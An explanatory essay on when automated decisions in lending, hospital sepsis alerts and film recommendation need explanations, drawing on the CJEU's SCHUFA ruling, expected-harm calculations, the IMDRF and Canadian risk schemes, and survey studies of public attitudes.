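# Explanations and the stakes of automated decisions in medicine, finance and platform recommendation

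## What does it mean to hand a decision to an automated system, and what would explain its output?

An automated system is software that takes in data about a person or a situation and returns an output, such as a ranking, a score or a warning, that a person or another program acts on. Banks use such systems to sort loan applications, hospitals use them to spot patients whose condition is getting worse, and online services use them to choose what each visitor sees first. Some systems apply rules that people wrote. Many newer ones use machine learning, in which a program works out its own rule from past cases. That rule can be so complex that even its developers cannot explain in plain terms why a given input led to a given output. The research field of explainable AI tries to provide such explanations.

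People disagree about how much an explanation of an automated decision is worth. In *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, Burkart and Huber (2020) express the common view that explanations matter for critical decisions, which involve human lives or a lot of money, but that a system that recommends products can do without them because its mistakes have little consequence. Testing that view requires some care with the words "decision" and "explanation", since each can refer to several things.

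### Three examples

A film service records what each subscriber has watched and what they gave up on halfway. Its recommender system, the software that picks items for a user from a large catalogue, compares that record with other people's and returns a ranked row of titles. The subscriber then presses play or scrolls past. Nunes and Jannach (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support*, reviewed 217 studies of explanations and grouped recommenders with medical expert systems as "advice-giving systems". The grouping makes technical sense, since both select from a limited set of options and a person usually makes the final decision, but it doesn't address the consequences of a bad selection.

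The loan refusal comes from a real case that reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that sells data on people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA uses a person's characteristics to calculate a score that estimates how likely they are to repay, and the lender acts on that score. According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the method assigns the person to a group of people with comparable characteristics and assumes that they will behave as the group did.

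The third example is a hospital warning about sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that doctors need to treat early. Northern Light Health's *Possible Adult Sepsis Alerts* (2025), a page of instructions for nurses at an American hospital group, describes a simple version. The nurse receives an alert when the patient's chart shows at least two signs of general inflammation and at least one of organ dysfunction. The nurse then notifies the clinician in charge, who decides what to do. Nebraska Medicine's tool, as UNMC (the University of Nebraska Medical Center) describes it, combines chart data into a risk score. Depending on the score, it prompts the nurse to screen for infection and, if the screening supports it, to start a protocol of laboratory tests and fluids and notify the clinician. The two hospitals use much the same inputs, but the Nebraska nurse can begin treatment before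 anyone else has looked at the patient.

### When advice works as a decision

Decision support gives a person output to weigh before deciding. In an automated decision, a system makes the decision and carries it out without a person choosing the outcome. All three examples are nominally decision support, because the subscriber picks the film, the lender decides on the loan, and clinicians treat the patient.

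A person can hand over a decision to a computer by degrees. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything unaided. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer goes ahead. At level 7 the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person. A film service that offers a row of titles is low on this scale. The same service moves up to level 6 when it starts the next episode unless the viewer stops it within a few seconds.

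In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) added that a single number is too crude to describe how automated a system is. They separated four functions, each of which can be automated to a different level: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A sepsis tool, for example, may do all of the analysis but leave treatment to clinicians.

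Their model also offers a way to choose the levels. Designers should first ask how a given level affects the mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill of the people who work with the system. They should then consider further criteria, including the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. Two tools with the same error rate can therefore warrant different levels if the worst result of a mistake is a spoiled evening for one and fluid in a patient's lungs for the other. The first step also bears on these consequences, because complacency is one of the main ways a wrong output gets past the person who should have stopped it.

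The levels describe how a system is designed to be used, but practice can differ. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case in a Henderson, Nevada, emergency department, where an alert flagged possible sepsis in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. Following protocol, the charge nurse told a colleague, Adam Hart, to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were not working well enough, and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A physician who overheard the argument instead ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

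This account relies on Hart's version of events. The hospital would not comment on the case, though it said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgment, and *Incident 1374* in the AI Incident Database uses the word "reportedly" throughout. If the account is accurate, the software only raised a flag. The protocol turned that flag into an order, which Hart had to either follow or disobey. He had just enough standing to refuse, and it still took a passing physician to settle the matter. A new recruit on a busier night might well have given the fluids.

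Hospitals can make it easier for clinicians to disagree with an automated system. The American Medical Association reported on a study of a sepsis tool whose alerts clinicians could confirm or dismiss, so disagreeing was a routine part of their work. The developers guessed that clinicians adopted the tool because it showed them which factors had triggered each alert.

The same problem arose in court in the loan case, where SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. The CJEU therefore held that producing the score is itself a decision when the score plays a determining role in granting credit.

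IAPP's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, disputes this premise on the grounds that credit agencies' contracts typically tell lenders not to decide on the score alone. Lenders may agree to this and still do so. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, noted that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks' conduct. If another lender's loan officers regularly look past a poor score, they could use the same number to support their own decisions.

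This means nobody can tell from a product description whether a system supports decisions or makes them. The obvious measure is how often people depart from the output, but a low rate may only mean that the output is usually right. Cases like Hart's are more informative, where the person has good evidence against the output and either acts on that evidence or defers to the output.

### Complex systems and secret ones

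A system is opaque, or a black box, when its users cannot follow how it turns inputs into outputs. Complexity or secrecy can cause this, and the remedies for each differ.

Decisions made by deep learning, the branch of machine learning behind most recent advances, are hard to explain because the models are so complex. Burkart and Huber point out that a deep model's decision depends on an enormous number of weights and parameters, which are often abstract and unconnected to anything in the real world. A bank could publish all of them without helping a rejected applicant understand the decision, and its own engineers might not understand it much better.

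SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined in broad terms how it calculates scores, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which elements went into the calculation and how much each one counted. Nothing in the judgment suggests that the formula was especially hard to understand, but even a simple formula is opaque to people who aren't allowed to see it. A court can remove this kind of opacity by ordering the company to disclose the formula, but disclosure would not make a model with millions of parameters understandable.

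Opacity also depends on what information a person has. The CJEU observed that a lender in this position generally does not have the details of the score either, so the only party OQ had dealt with could not have explained the refusal even if it had wanted to. The simple sepsis alert at Northern Light Health is transparent to the nurse, because she can check the published criteria against the chart.

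### Three questions about a refusal

In everyday speech almost any clarifying remark counts as an explanation. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, adopt a narrower definition: a description, in terms a person can understand, of how a decision-maker took a particular set of inputs and reached a particular conclusion. To be useful, they add, it should let an observer tell how far a given input influenced or settled the output. In practice that means answering at least one of three questions:

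- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different-looking cases the same one?

The answers can differ. Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 100 points and lends to anyone who finishes with 60 or more. One applicant loses 30 points for two missed payments, 12 for a short credit history and 8 for a modest income. She finishes with 50, so the lender refuses her.

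The answer to the first question is a ranked list: missed payments, credit history, income. The second question has to be asked separately for each factor. Without the missed payments she would have scored 80, and with a longer credit history 62, so either change would have got her the loan. A higher income would have raised her score only to 58, so although income contributed to the refusal, a pay rise alone would not have reversed it. An applicant who heard only the first answer could easily spend a year working only on her income.

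For the third question, suppose a neighbour has the same income and the same short history but missed only one payment, which lost him 15 points. He scores 65 and gets his loan, and the applicant's second missed payment explains the difference. If the neighbour had also missed two payments and still got the loan, the applicant would have reason to suspect that the lender had used a factor it did not list, or had counted a listed one differently for the two of them. As an example of the second possibility, Doshi-Velez and colleagues say that a bank may properly let income decide a loan application but should not rely on it to different degrees in apparently similar cases.

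OQ received none of these answers. She learned her score and, roughly, how SCHUFA calculates scores. She also believed some of SCHUFA's data on her was incorrect, but without the factors and their weights she could not tell whether the disputed entries had lowered her score.

SCHUFA could have told her more without publishing its formula. Doshi-Velez and colleagues stress that explanation is distinct from transparency. We can ask a loan officer why he refused an application without tracing the signals in his brain. Similarly, we can test software by changing a single input, running the case again and seeing whether the output changes. To find out whether race affected a refusal, an examiner could resubmit the application with only the race altered. This weakens the trade secrecy defence but does not eliminate it, since enough of these answers, pooled, would begin to reveal the formula.

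The test has limits. A system can reconstruct race or age from other data, such as shopping patterns, and changing the field marked "race" would not reveal that. Some inputs also have no everyday name. A clinical system may take in tens of thousands of variables, which somebody has to translate into terms like "high blood pressure" before any of the three questions makes sense to a doctor.

### Descriptions and justifications

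A description of the whole system sets out the rules it follows without referring to any one case. SCHUFA's outline of its methods was a description of this sort. Such a description can be enough when the model is interpretable, meaning simple enough for a person to follow its working directly. The invented lender's points scheme is an interpretable model, and anyone who has the full scheme can work out their own result. With a complex model, a general description doesn't show how the model reached an individual result, so Burkart and Huber separate methods that explain a model as a whole from methods that explain single predictions.

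A justification argues that a decision was sensible. Burkart and Huber, drawing on work by Or Biran and Courtenay Cotton, note that one can produce a justification even for a black box. The invented lender might tell its applicant that people who score below 60 default far more often than people who score above it. If true, that is a good defence of the cut-off, but it doesn't explain where she lost her 50 points. Writers do not always distinguish justifications from explanations. Doshi-Velez and colleagues, for example, refer to "reasons or justifications" when they introduce their definition.

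Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, also distinguish explanations from mere reasons. An algorithm's "no" is a reason for a refusal, but it doesn't explain the refusal, just as "because I said so" doesn't explain to a child why there is no more candy. On their account, a reason becomes an explanation only for a particular person with a particular purpose. It must be relevant to that purpose, enable the person to act in a more informed way, and be at least approximately true. Accepting approximate truth is contestable, because an approximation can be wrong about the borderline case someone is asking about. The other two conditions help in choosing among the three questions. A rejected applicant mostly wants to know what she could change, while a regulator looking for discrimination will want to compare similar cases.

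An explanation of the alert would have listed the readings that pointed to sepsis, but Hart's objection was to giving fluids to a patient with failing kidneys. The protocol, not the software, called for fluids, so they would have been the wrong treatment even if the flag had been correct and its explanation flawless. Hart needed to know whether the people who wrote the protocol had allowed for dialysis patients, and he could not have learned that from any account of the software's inputs.

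## How does the severity of a possible error set the stakes?

Severity is how much harm results if someone acts on a particular wrong output. The stakes also depend on how often errors happen and how many are caught. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, focus on the single wrong decision. Like Burkart and Huber, they think explanations matter most where one mistake can endanger a life or lose a lot of money. They don't say how severe an error has to be before an explanation becomes necessary, or how much the explanation would help.

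### Expected harm

The model below is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

expected harm = N × e × (1 − d) × S

N is the number of decisions, e is the share that are wrong, d is the share of wrong decisions that someone catches in time, and S is the severity of each error that no one catches in time.

Suppose a lender's system handles 10,000 loan applications a year and gets 5% of them wrong. All 500 errors are decisions to refuse people who would have repaid. Staff catch 20% of the errors, or 100, before the refusal goes out. The other 400 applicants have to borrow elsewhere at an extra cost of $2,000 each, or $800,000 in total.

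If the lender would have earned $1,000 on each of those loans, it loses $400,000, half of what the applicants lose. But the lender decides how much to spend on preventing errors, and the applicants have no say in it.

A lender could reduce the harm by making the system more accurate, catching more errors or making each error easier to correct. An explanation that staff read before a refusal goes out reduces it mainly by helping them catch errors.

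### When an explanation is worth its cost

Suppose the lender now gives its staff an explanation of every output, and reading and checking it costs c per decision. The share of errors that staff catch rises from d to d + Δd. Expected harm per decision falls from e × (1 − d) × S to e × (1 − d − Δd) × S. The difference is e × Δd × S, so the explanation is worth its cost when

e × Δd × S > c

Suppose explanations raise the share of errors caught from 20% to 30% (Δd = 0.1), and each check takes $10 of staff time. With e at 0.05, the check pays only if S is above $2,000. The lender in the example exactly breaks even, since checking all 10,000 applications costs $100,000 and saves 50 applicants $2,000 each. If we add the lender's own loss of $1,000 per error, the checks are clearly worthwhile. But a lender that counts only its own losses won't run the checks, because each one costs $10 and saves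 it an average of $5.

Alternatively, the lender could check only refusals. If it refuses 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants, and all 500 errors are among them, then a quarter of the outputs that staff check are wrong. The $10 check is then worth its cost whenever S is above $400.

A film service gets many more of its outputs wrong. Suppose half its suggestions are bad, and each bad one that a viewer starts watching wastes time worth $1. With the same Δd of 0.1, an explanation saves the viewer five cents on average. For someone who values an hour at $20, that is worth nine seconds of reading. A short line about the film's resemblance to one the viewer liked might be worth reading, but a page of reasons would not be. The total harm can still be large if a platform makes billions of recommendations.

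ICO's *Task 1*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, draws a similar contrast between a system that sorts customer complaints for a luxury retailer and one that sorts patients in a critical care unit. It places a much lower burden of explanation on the retailer. The model supports that ranking only if explanations help the hospital's staff catch errors.

We can't infer from an error's severity whether explanations help people catch it. Researchers have to measure Δd, the change in the share of errors caught, by watching people work with and without explanations. It is zero if the explanation contains nothing that bears on the error or staff have no time to read it, and negative if a plausible explanation reassures someone who would otherwise have been suspicious. With a Δd of −0.05, the lender's staff would miss 25 more errors a year, at a cost to applicants of $50,000, and the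 lender would still have spent $100,000 on the checks.

Because S multiplies Δd, high severity makes a helpful explanation more valuable and a misleading one more harmful. Anyone who argues that critical decisions need explanations therefore has to show both that the errors are serious and that the explanations help catch them.

The formula also leaves out the correct outputs that staff might overturn because of an explanation. The lender's system gets 9,500 applications right. If staff wrongly reversed 1% of these, they would create 95 new errors while catching 50 existing ones.

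### When a missed case is worse than a false alarm

In medicine, missing a disease is often much worse than raising a false alarm. This difference affects when a system should issue a warning.

Let p be the probability that a patient has sepsis. Call the cost of a false alarm, or false positive, C_FP, and the cost of a missed case, or false negative, C_FN. Raising the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the patient may be well. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_FN. It is therefore better to act when

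p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If missing sepsis and raising a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for raising an alarm is a 50% probability of sepsis. If missing sepsis is 50 times worse, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%.

Consider 1,000 patients who each have a 3% chance of sepsis. About 30 have it and 970 don't. If a false alarm does one unit of harm and a missed case does 50, alerting staff to all 1,000 patients does 970 units of harm, while alerting them to none does 1,500. The hospital should therefore raise all the alarms, even though 97% of them will be false. A nurse who responds to dozens of these may conclude that the software is broken when it is working as its designers intended. A list of the readings behind each alert wouldn't correct that impression. She would need to know where the designers set the threshold and why.

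The right threshold also depends on what happens after the alarm. If an alert prompts a clinician to look at the patient, a false alarm takes a few minutes of their time. Giving fluids to someone who doesn't need them is riskier. If that raised the harm of a false alarm to ten units, the threshold would rise to 10/60, or about 17%. The formula also applies only when the action is correct for a patient who has the disease, so no threshold would have helped in Adam Hart's case.

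Lenders face the same choice with different stakes. Suppose our lender loses $6,000 on a loan that goes bad and earns $1,000 on one that doesn't. It makes the most money by refusing anyone whose chance of default is above 1,000/7,000, or about 14%. About 86% of the people just above that threshold would have repaid. If the lender also counted the $2,000 that a wrongly refused applicant loses, it would refuse only people whose chance of default was above a third. Some wrongful refusals therefore result from the lender's choice of threshold, which an explanation of how the software calculated the probability would not reveal.

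### What the average hides

Expected harm is an average, and two systems with the same average can carry very different risks.

The $800,000 in the loan example could be 400 losses of $2,000 or a single loss of $800,000. A lender that discovers a mistake can repay the extra interest, but a hospital can't reverse a death from untreated sepsis. Severity also varies from person to person. An extra $2,000 may be a nuisance to one applicant but cause another to lose her home, and an average doesn't show that difference.

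Errors can also share a cause. A single fault in an automated system can affect every applicant, whereas a loan officer's bad habit affects only her own cases. Suppose the lender's system makes no mistakes for nineteen months, then a data supplier changes a file format and every decision in the twentieth month is wrong. If the number of applications is steady, the error rate over the whole period is still 5%. But staff have had nineteen months to learn that checking is a waste of time, and the lender now has to deal with a month's worth of wronged applicants at once.

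Samek and Müller describe a shared fault of this kind in a prize-winning image classifier, which recognised horses by a copyright watermark that many of the horse photographs carried. Neither the competition's organisers nor its entrants noticed for years. Samek and Müller note that an explanation of a single image can be enough to expose such a fault. This kind of explanation is for developers, who pay for it once, unlike the lender's $10 checks. The repair then benefits every later user, so the explanation could be worthwhile even for a film service whose viewers would never read it.

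Slow or missing feedback is another problem. A viewer knows within minutes that a film was a poor choice, but a lender may wait years to learn that a loan was a mistake. It usually never learns that a refusal was wrong, because the applicant had no loan to repay. Its records therefore include the defaults but not the wrongful refusals, which makes the system look more accurate than it is.

This makes e hard to know. If a system is tested on only 100 cases and gets every one right, its true error rate could still be almost 3% at the 95% confidence level, which would mean nearly 300 errors over 10,000 decisions. The test is also informative only if its cases resemble the ones the system will handle in use. The horse classifier did well on test photographs because they had the same watermark as its training photographs.

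A system is potentially unsafe when a wrong output can do serious or irreversible harm, people are likely to act on it before anyone notices the mistake, and nobody has good evidence of how often the system is wrong where it is being used. The danger grows if one fault can affect many people at once. Opacity adds to the danger by making it harder to spot a wrong output and harder for developers to find a fault that affects many people. But an interpretable formula can also be unsafe if nobody has tested it or staff have no time to question it.

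### A severity scale for medical software

Some laws list high-risk uses, as the EU's AI Act does. Other official schemes set out criteria that people can apply to any system in their field. In *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, set out such a scheme for medical software that isn't part of a physical device.

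The scheme combines two factors. One is the patient's situation:

- **Critical:** accurate or prompt action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. The patients may be fragile, and the treatment is a major one.
- **Serious:** accurate diagnosis or treatment matters for avoiding unnecessary procedures or lasting harm, but the disease progresses moderately, is often curable and doesn't usually call for urgent action.
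- **Non-serious:** the disease progresses slowly and predictably, and needs only minor, normally non-invasive treatment.

The other factor is how much the software's output matters to the clinical decision. Software can treat or diagnose, which leads to immediate or near-term action. It can "drive" clinical management, for example by picking out early signs of disease or guiding the next test. Or it can inform clinicians without triggering any action soon. The two factors together determine the software's category, from I, the lowest impact, to IV, the highest.

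| Patient's situation | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software that decides whether a skin lesion is malignant is in Category IV, while software that photographs the lesion and tracks its growth, to add to what a clinician already knows, is in Category III. By these criteria, a sepsis alert would probably also be in Category III, because it looks for early signs of a life-threatening condition.

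However, the category depends on the manufacturer's intended use. When a hospital's protocol turns the alert into an order, as in Hart's account, the output influences the decision more than its category suggests.

IMDRF's criteria for severity also include the chance of catching an error, which is a separate factor in the expected-harm model. In a critical situation, time pressure may limit the user's ability to reflect on the output. A serious situation moves more slowly, so the user has a chance to detect a wrong recommendation. Because patients and other lay users may be less able to detect one, IMDRF treats a serious situation as critical when they use the software without professional support.

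IMDRF's own examples show how much judgement it takes to assign a category. IMDRF puts a calculator that helps diabetic patients choose an insulin dose in Category II because it considers the condition not normally time-critical. But an insulin overdose can be dangerous within hours, and a patient using the calculator alone is a lay user without support. IMDRF's rule on lay users would move the calculator up to Category III.

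A tool's transparency does not affect its IMDRF category. IMDRF says transparency can raise or lower the danger to patients, as can the user's ability to detect wrong outputs and the strength of the clinical evidence, but it leaves manufacturers and users to consider transparency after they have settled the category. An opaque diagnostic tool therefore gets the same rating as an interpretable one with the same purpose, which is sensible if the aim is to measure the harm an error could do.

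IMDRF says the framework is not a regulatory classification and does not replace national rules. But IMDRF (2025) still refers to it in later work on software risk, and the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, reproduces the table on its website.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making directly links severity to explanation. It applies to federal departments, so it doesn't cover private lenders or film services. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers systems that support administrative decisions as well as those that make them, so a department can't avoid it by describing its system as decision support.

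Canada's government amended the Directive on Automated Decision-Making on June 24, 2025 (Government of Canada, *Progress on AI in government*). The table gives the main criteria and duties in the text it had proposed for that amendment (Government of Canada, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, 2024).

| Level | Likely effects of the decision | Explanation | Who makes the final decision |
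|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; easily reversible and brief | A published account of how the system works in general | The system may; staff can override it |
| II | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | The published account, plus individual reasons for a refusal or regulatory action | The system may; staff can override it |
| III | High; difficult to reverse and potentially ongoing | As at Level II | A person |
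| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | As at Level II | A person |

The relevant effects are on people's rights, equality, dignity, privacy, autonomy, health and economic interests, and on ecosystems. The adopted wording may differ from the proposal in its details. The 2023 version, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, divided explanations the same way, with general ones at Level I and individual ones from Level II upwards.

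The proposed text requires an individual explanation to describe the main factors behind the output, for instance by giving the scoring or the weights of certain factors, and how officials used the output. OQ wanted much of the same information from SCHUFA. The text doesn't require the department to say what change would have reversed the refusal, although someone who knew all the weights might work that out. Limiting individual reasons to refusals and regulatory action also makes economic sense, for the same reason that the invented lender got more from its checks when it limited them to refusals.

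Canada's proposed scheme entitles anyone who suffers a moderately important refusal to an explanation. This duty to explain individual decisions begins at Level II and stays the same at higher levels. When the effects are more severe and an error could be irreversible, the scheme adds other safeguards. A person must make the final decision from Level III, and at Level IV the department must also consult at least two outside experts and get approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government spending. The EDPS (2026), the EU's data protection supervisor, similarly wants human oversight to be more formal and fail-safe where the risk to people's rights is high.

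Departments determine a system's impact level with a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points in total. A score of up to 25% of the maximum means Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV.

The questions about the decision's impact, including its duration and reversibility, are worth 52 points, fewer than the 55 for questions about data. A system with the worst possible impact score and no points elsewhere would score 31%, which is Level II. Real high-impact systems would usually score points in other areas too, but the level clearly depends on more than severity. Opacity also counts a little, unlike in IMDRF's scheme, because the questions about the algorithm, worth up to 15 points in total, include its ability to explain its outputs.

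A department can lower its score with good safeguards. If it earns at least 80% of the points available for consultation and risk reduction, the tool deducts 15% from its raw score. A project with 90 risk points would score 53%, which is Level III. The deduction would lower that to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II, where the proposed text no longer requires a person to make the final decision. That may be reasonable if the safeguards work, but an error that gets past them would be just as harmful as before.

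The tool deals less well with unknowns, including an unknown error rate. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option for any question they can't answer. On the risk questions, a department that knows little about its system can therefore end up with a lower impact level, and lighter duties, than one that has investigated the same system and found problems.

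## When do people ask for an explanation, and when do they do without one?

People say in surveys that they ask for explanations when the stakes are high, and everyday cases suggest the same. Someone whose bank refuses a loan is much more likely to want the reasons than a viewer who gets a poor film suggestion, who will usually scroll past it. People behave less consistently in experiments, partly because the person who can look at an explanation often isn't the one who would suffer from an error.

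### Two exemptions

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that an automated system doesn't need to explain its outputs if unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or if the problem is well studied and the system has proved itself enough in real use that people trust it even though it isn't perfect. Their examples of systems that run without explanations are ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance.

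Collision avoidance can do without explanations only because of its record. An error could kill everyone on board two aircraft, which is as severe as anything in a hospital. If Doshi-Velez and Kim are right, severity alone doesn't make an explanation necessary, and the common view that critical decisions need one is at best incomplete. In the expected-harm model, a system can do without explanations if S is small, or if e is small and somebody has measured it properly.

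Doshi-Velez and Kim trace the need for explanations to incompleteness. A problem is incomplete when nobody has specified everything the system should get right, so no test can cover all of it. They distinguish this from uncertainty, as in an estimate of a missile's position, where engineers can calculate how far off the estimate is likely to be. One of their examples of incompleteness is a clinical system that aims to control cholesterol but ignores how likely patients are to stick to the treatment. It could do well on its own measure and still recommend drugs that patients soon stop taking.

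Lending has the same problem, because a lender can measure how often its borrowers default but can't fully translate "don't discriminate" into a formula. Even if the lender protects the groups it has thought of, its system may be biased in ways nobody considered. A long record of accurate default predictions wouldn't rule that out, so the case for exempting a credit score from explanation is weaker than it is for a collision avoidance system. Doshi-Velez and Kim say explanations are one way to make the gaps visible in such cases.

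### When people expect a decision-maker to explain

In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Finale Doshi-Velez and colleagues from law, computer science and cognitive science look at what society already expects of human decision-makers. They write that a doctor who explained every diagnosis to another doctor might make fewer mistakes but would also see fewer patients, because explaining takes time. Newly qualified doctors therefore have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, while experienced doctors, who make fewer errors and whose time is worth more, do not.

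They find that people expect an explanation when three conditions hold:

- **The decision affects someone other than the person who made it.** An investor who loses his own savings owes nobody an account of his strategy, but if he loses a client's money, the client may be entitled to one.
- **Someone could use the answer.** It might lead to compensation or to better decisions in future. A casino that loses a round of roulette has no use for the gambler's reasons, because it can't get the money back and the situation won't repeat itself.
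- **There is some reason to suspect an error.** The decision-maker may have relied on something irrelevant, such as a surgeon who postpones an operation because of the phase of the moon. The result may make no sense, or the decision-maker may have a motive to decide badly.

These conditions are matters of degree. If a harm is serious and easy to correct, people need less evidence of a mistake, though still some, before they demand an explanation. If they have strong evidence of a mistake, they may demand an explanation even for a minor harm.

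OQ, the woman whose loan application failed because of her SCHUFA score, met all three conditions. The refusal harmed her, a correction to her data might have changed her score, and she believed that some of the data was wrong. A film suggestion also affects the viewer, but the viewer can do little with the reasons for a bad suggestion, and an occasional bad suggestion is not a sign that anything has gone wrong.

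Requiring grounds for suspicion is a problem when a system is opaque. A lender may send the same letter to applicants it wrongly refuses and those it rightly refuses. Without the reasons, applicants can't tell whether their refusal was wrong, so the person with the best claim to an explanation may have no grounds for demanding it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues partly address this by noting that people may want explanations even if nothing looks wrong, when a decision-maker handles highly consequential decisions and could gain by making them badly. Their example is company directors, but the reasoning would also apply to a lender that profits from a threshold that turns away many people who would have repaid.

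Now that computers make the decisions, explanations take less time to produce, but someone still has to spend time reading them. Olckers, Vidler and Walsh (2022), in *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?*, point out that an algorithm can generate explanations in seconds that would take a hiring manager hours.

### Everyday software

Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012), in *Are Explanations Always Important?*, studied how people felt about explanations from low-cost systems in everyday use that adapt their behaviour or appearance to each user. The 21 people they interviewed first could sometimes understand a system without an explanation, and tended to think that looking at one wouldn't be worth the effort. The researchers then asked 14 people to keep a diary for two weeks, and these participants wanted an explanation in only 7% of their entries.

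This fits the earlier calculation that the reasons for a film suggestion were worth about nine seconds of a viewer's time. But 14 people is a small group, and the software they used is well over a decade old. The 7% figure is also a share of diary entries, which may mostly describe occasions when the software did what its user expected. The figure may therefore reflect satisfaction with the software more than indifference to explanations.

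TUN's *When Do We Want AI to Explain Itself?*, a news report, describes an experiment with a fictitious dating site that supposedly used AI. Participants' desire to understand the system depended on whether it met, exceeded or fell short of their expectations. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) compares targeted advertising with loan applications and looks at counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have had to be different for them to get another result. These were unpopular unless they followed a bad outcome such as a refusal.

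People seem to ask for an explanation when a result surprises or disappoints them. This is reasonable when errors are obvious, as they are with film recommendations. It works less well when a sepsis tool gives no alert for a patient who is getting worse, because the error looks the same as the correct absence of an alert for a healthy patient.

Opacity can put people off even when little is at stake. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment with a system that recommended jokes. People who perceived the system as opaque avoided relying on it, even when they knew that it picked jokes better than humans did. A short explanation might therefore help a company persuade people to use its recommender.

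A larger objection is that the exemption for low-stakes systems covers the people who use a system, but not necessarily those who build and maintain it. Bunt and colleagues asked users, and a developer may need reasons that a user doesn't, as the case of the horse classifier and the watermark showed. Olckers and colleagues say that data analysts are currently the main beneficiaries of explainable AI. Analysts use explanations to check their models, and the explanations seldom reach the people the models make decisions about.

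### What people say about high stakes

Writers on AI often assume that people want explanations for serious decisions. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues imagine ten AI doctors who diagnose stomach cancer and recommend chemotherapy and radiotherapy. They say most people would want the cancer pointed out on the scan, which is plausible, but they offer no data.

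Nussberger and colleagues ran seven studies with a total of 2,475 people in the US and the UK. In the first, 170 Americans each read 20 short descriptions of AI systems, which ranged from allocating medical treatment to helping with photos. They rated how important it was that each system be explainable, "even if it performs accurately", from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important). "Explainable" meant that a person could know and understand, in non-technical terms, how the AI arrived at its decision. The median rating was 5 for a system that reviewed parole cases, 3 for one that reported political news and 2 for one that organised pictures.

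Half the participants read about systems that made recommendations to a person, and half read about systems that decided on the person's behalf. The ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups. Participants wanted reasons about equally in both cases, even though regulators and courts put a lot of effort into separating decision support from automated decisions.

Two further studies sampled 258 people in the US and 246 in the UK, matching each national population by age, sex and ethnicity. Nine raters who didn't know the researchers' hypotheses sorted the systems into low, medium and high stakes. In the US sample, participants rated explainability 0.93 points higher for medium-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones, and 1.49 points higher for high-stakes uses, a large gap on a scale that spans four points. The UK figures were almost identical, at 0.95 and 1.52.

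However, parole and holiday photos differ in many ways besides the stakes. In Study 2, Nussberger and colleagues therefore varied the stakes within the same use. In the five scenarios, an AI allocated vaccines, sent first responders after a hurricane, reviewed insurance claims, made hiring decisions or prioritised standby passengers for a flight. Each scenario had four versions, in which the stakes were high or low and the resource being allocated was scarce or plentiful. The 84 participants rated explainability 0.85 points higher when the stakes were high and 0.49 points higher when the resource was scarce, and neither effect depended on the other.

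The scarcity result matters for loans and jobs because people want to know that scarce things are handed out fairly, a concern separate from how much harm a mistake would do. Some of the demand for reasons after a loan refusal may therefore have little to do with how much harm a wrong refusal would cause.

A weakness of Study 2 is that every participant saw all four versions of each scenario. A person who reads both a high-stakes and a low-stakes version can see what the researchers changed, and may feel that the two should get different ratings. The earlier studies also let each participant compare many uses. None of these studies shows how much the stakes matter to someone considering a single decision, which is how people encounter these systems in practice.

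### Accuracy against explanation

In the studies so far, participants could ask for an explanation without giving anything up. Nussberger and colleagues then looked at accuracy, first asking 261 people to rate how important explainability was, separately for AI models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. The ratings fell only slightly as accuracy rose, and averaged at least 3.72 at every level. People apparently don't regard 90% accuracy as a substitute for reasons, though 90% is also far below the record Doshi-Velez and Kim have in mind when they exempt collision avoidance from the need for explanation.

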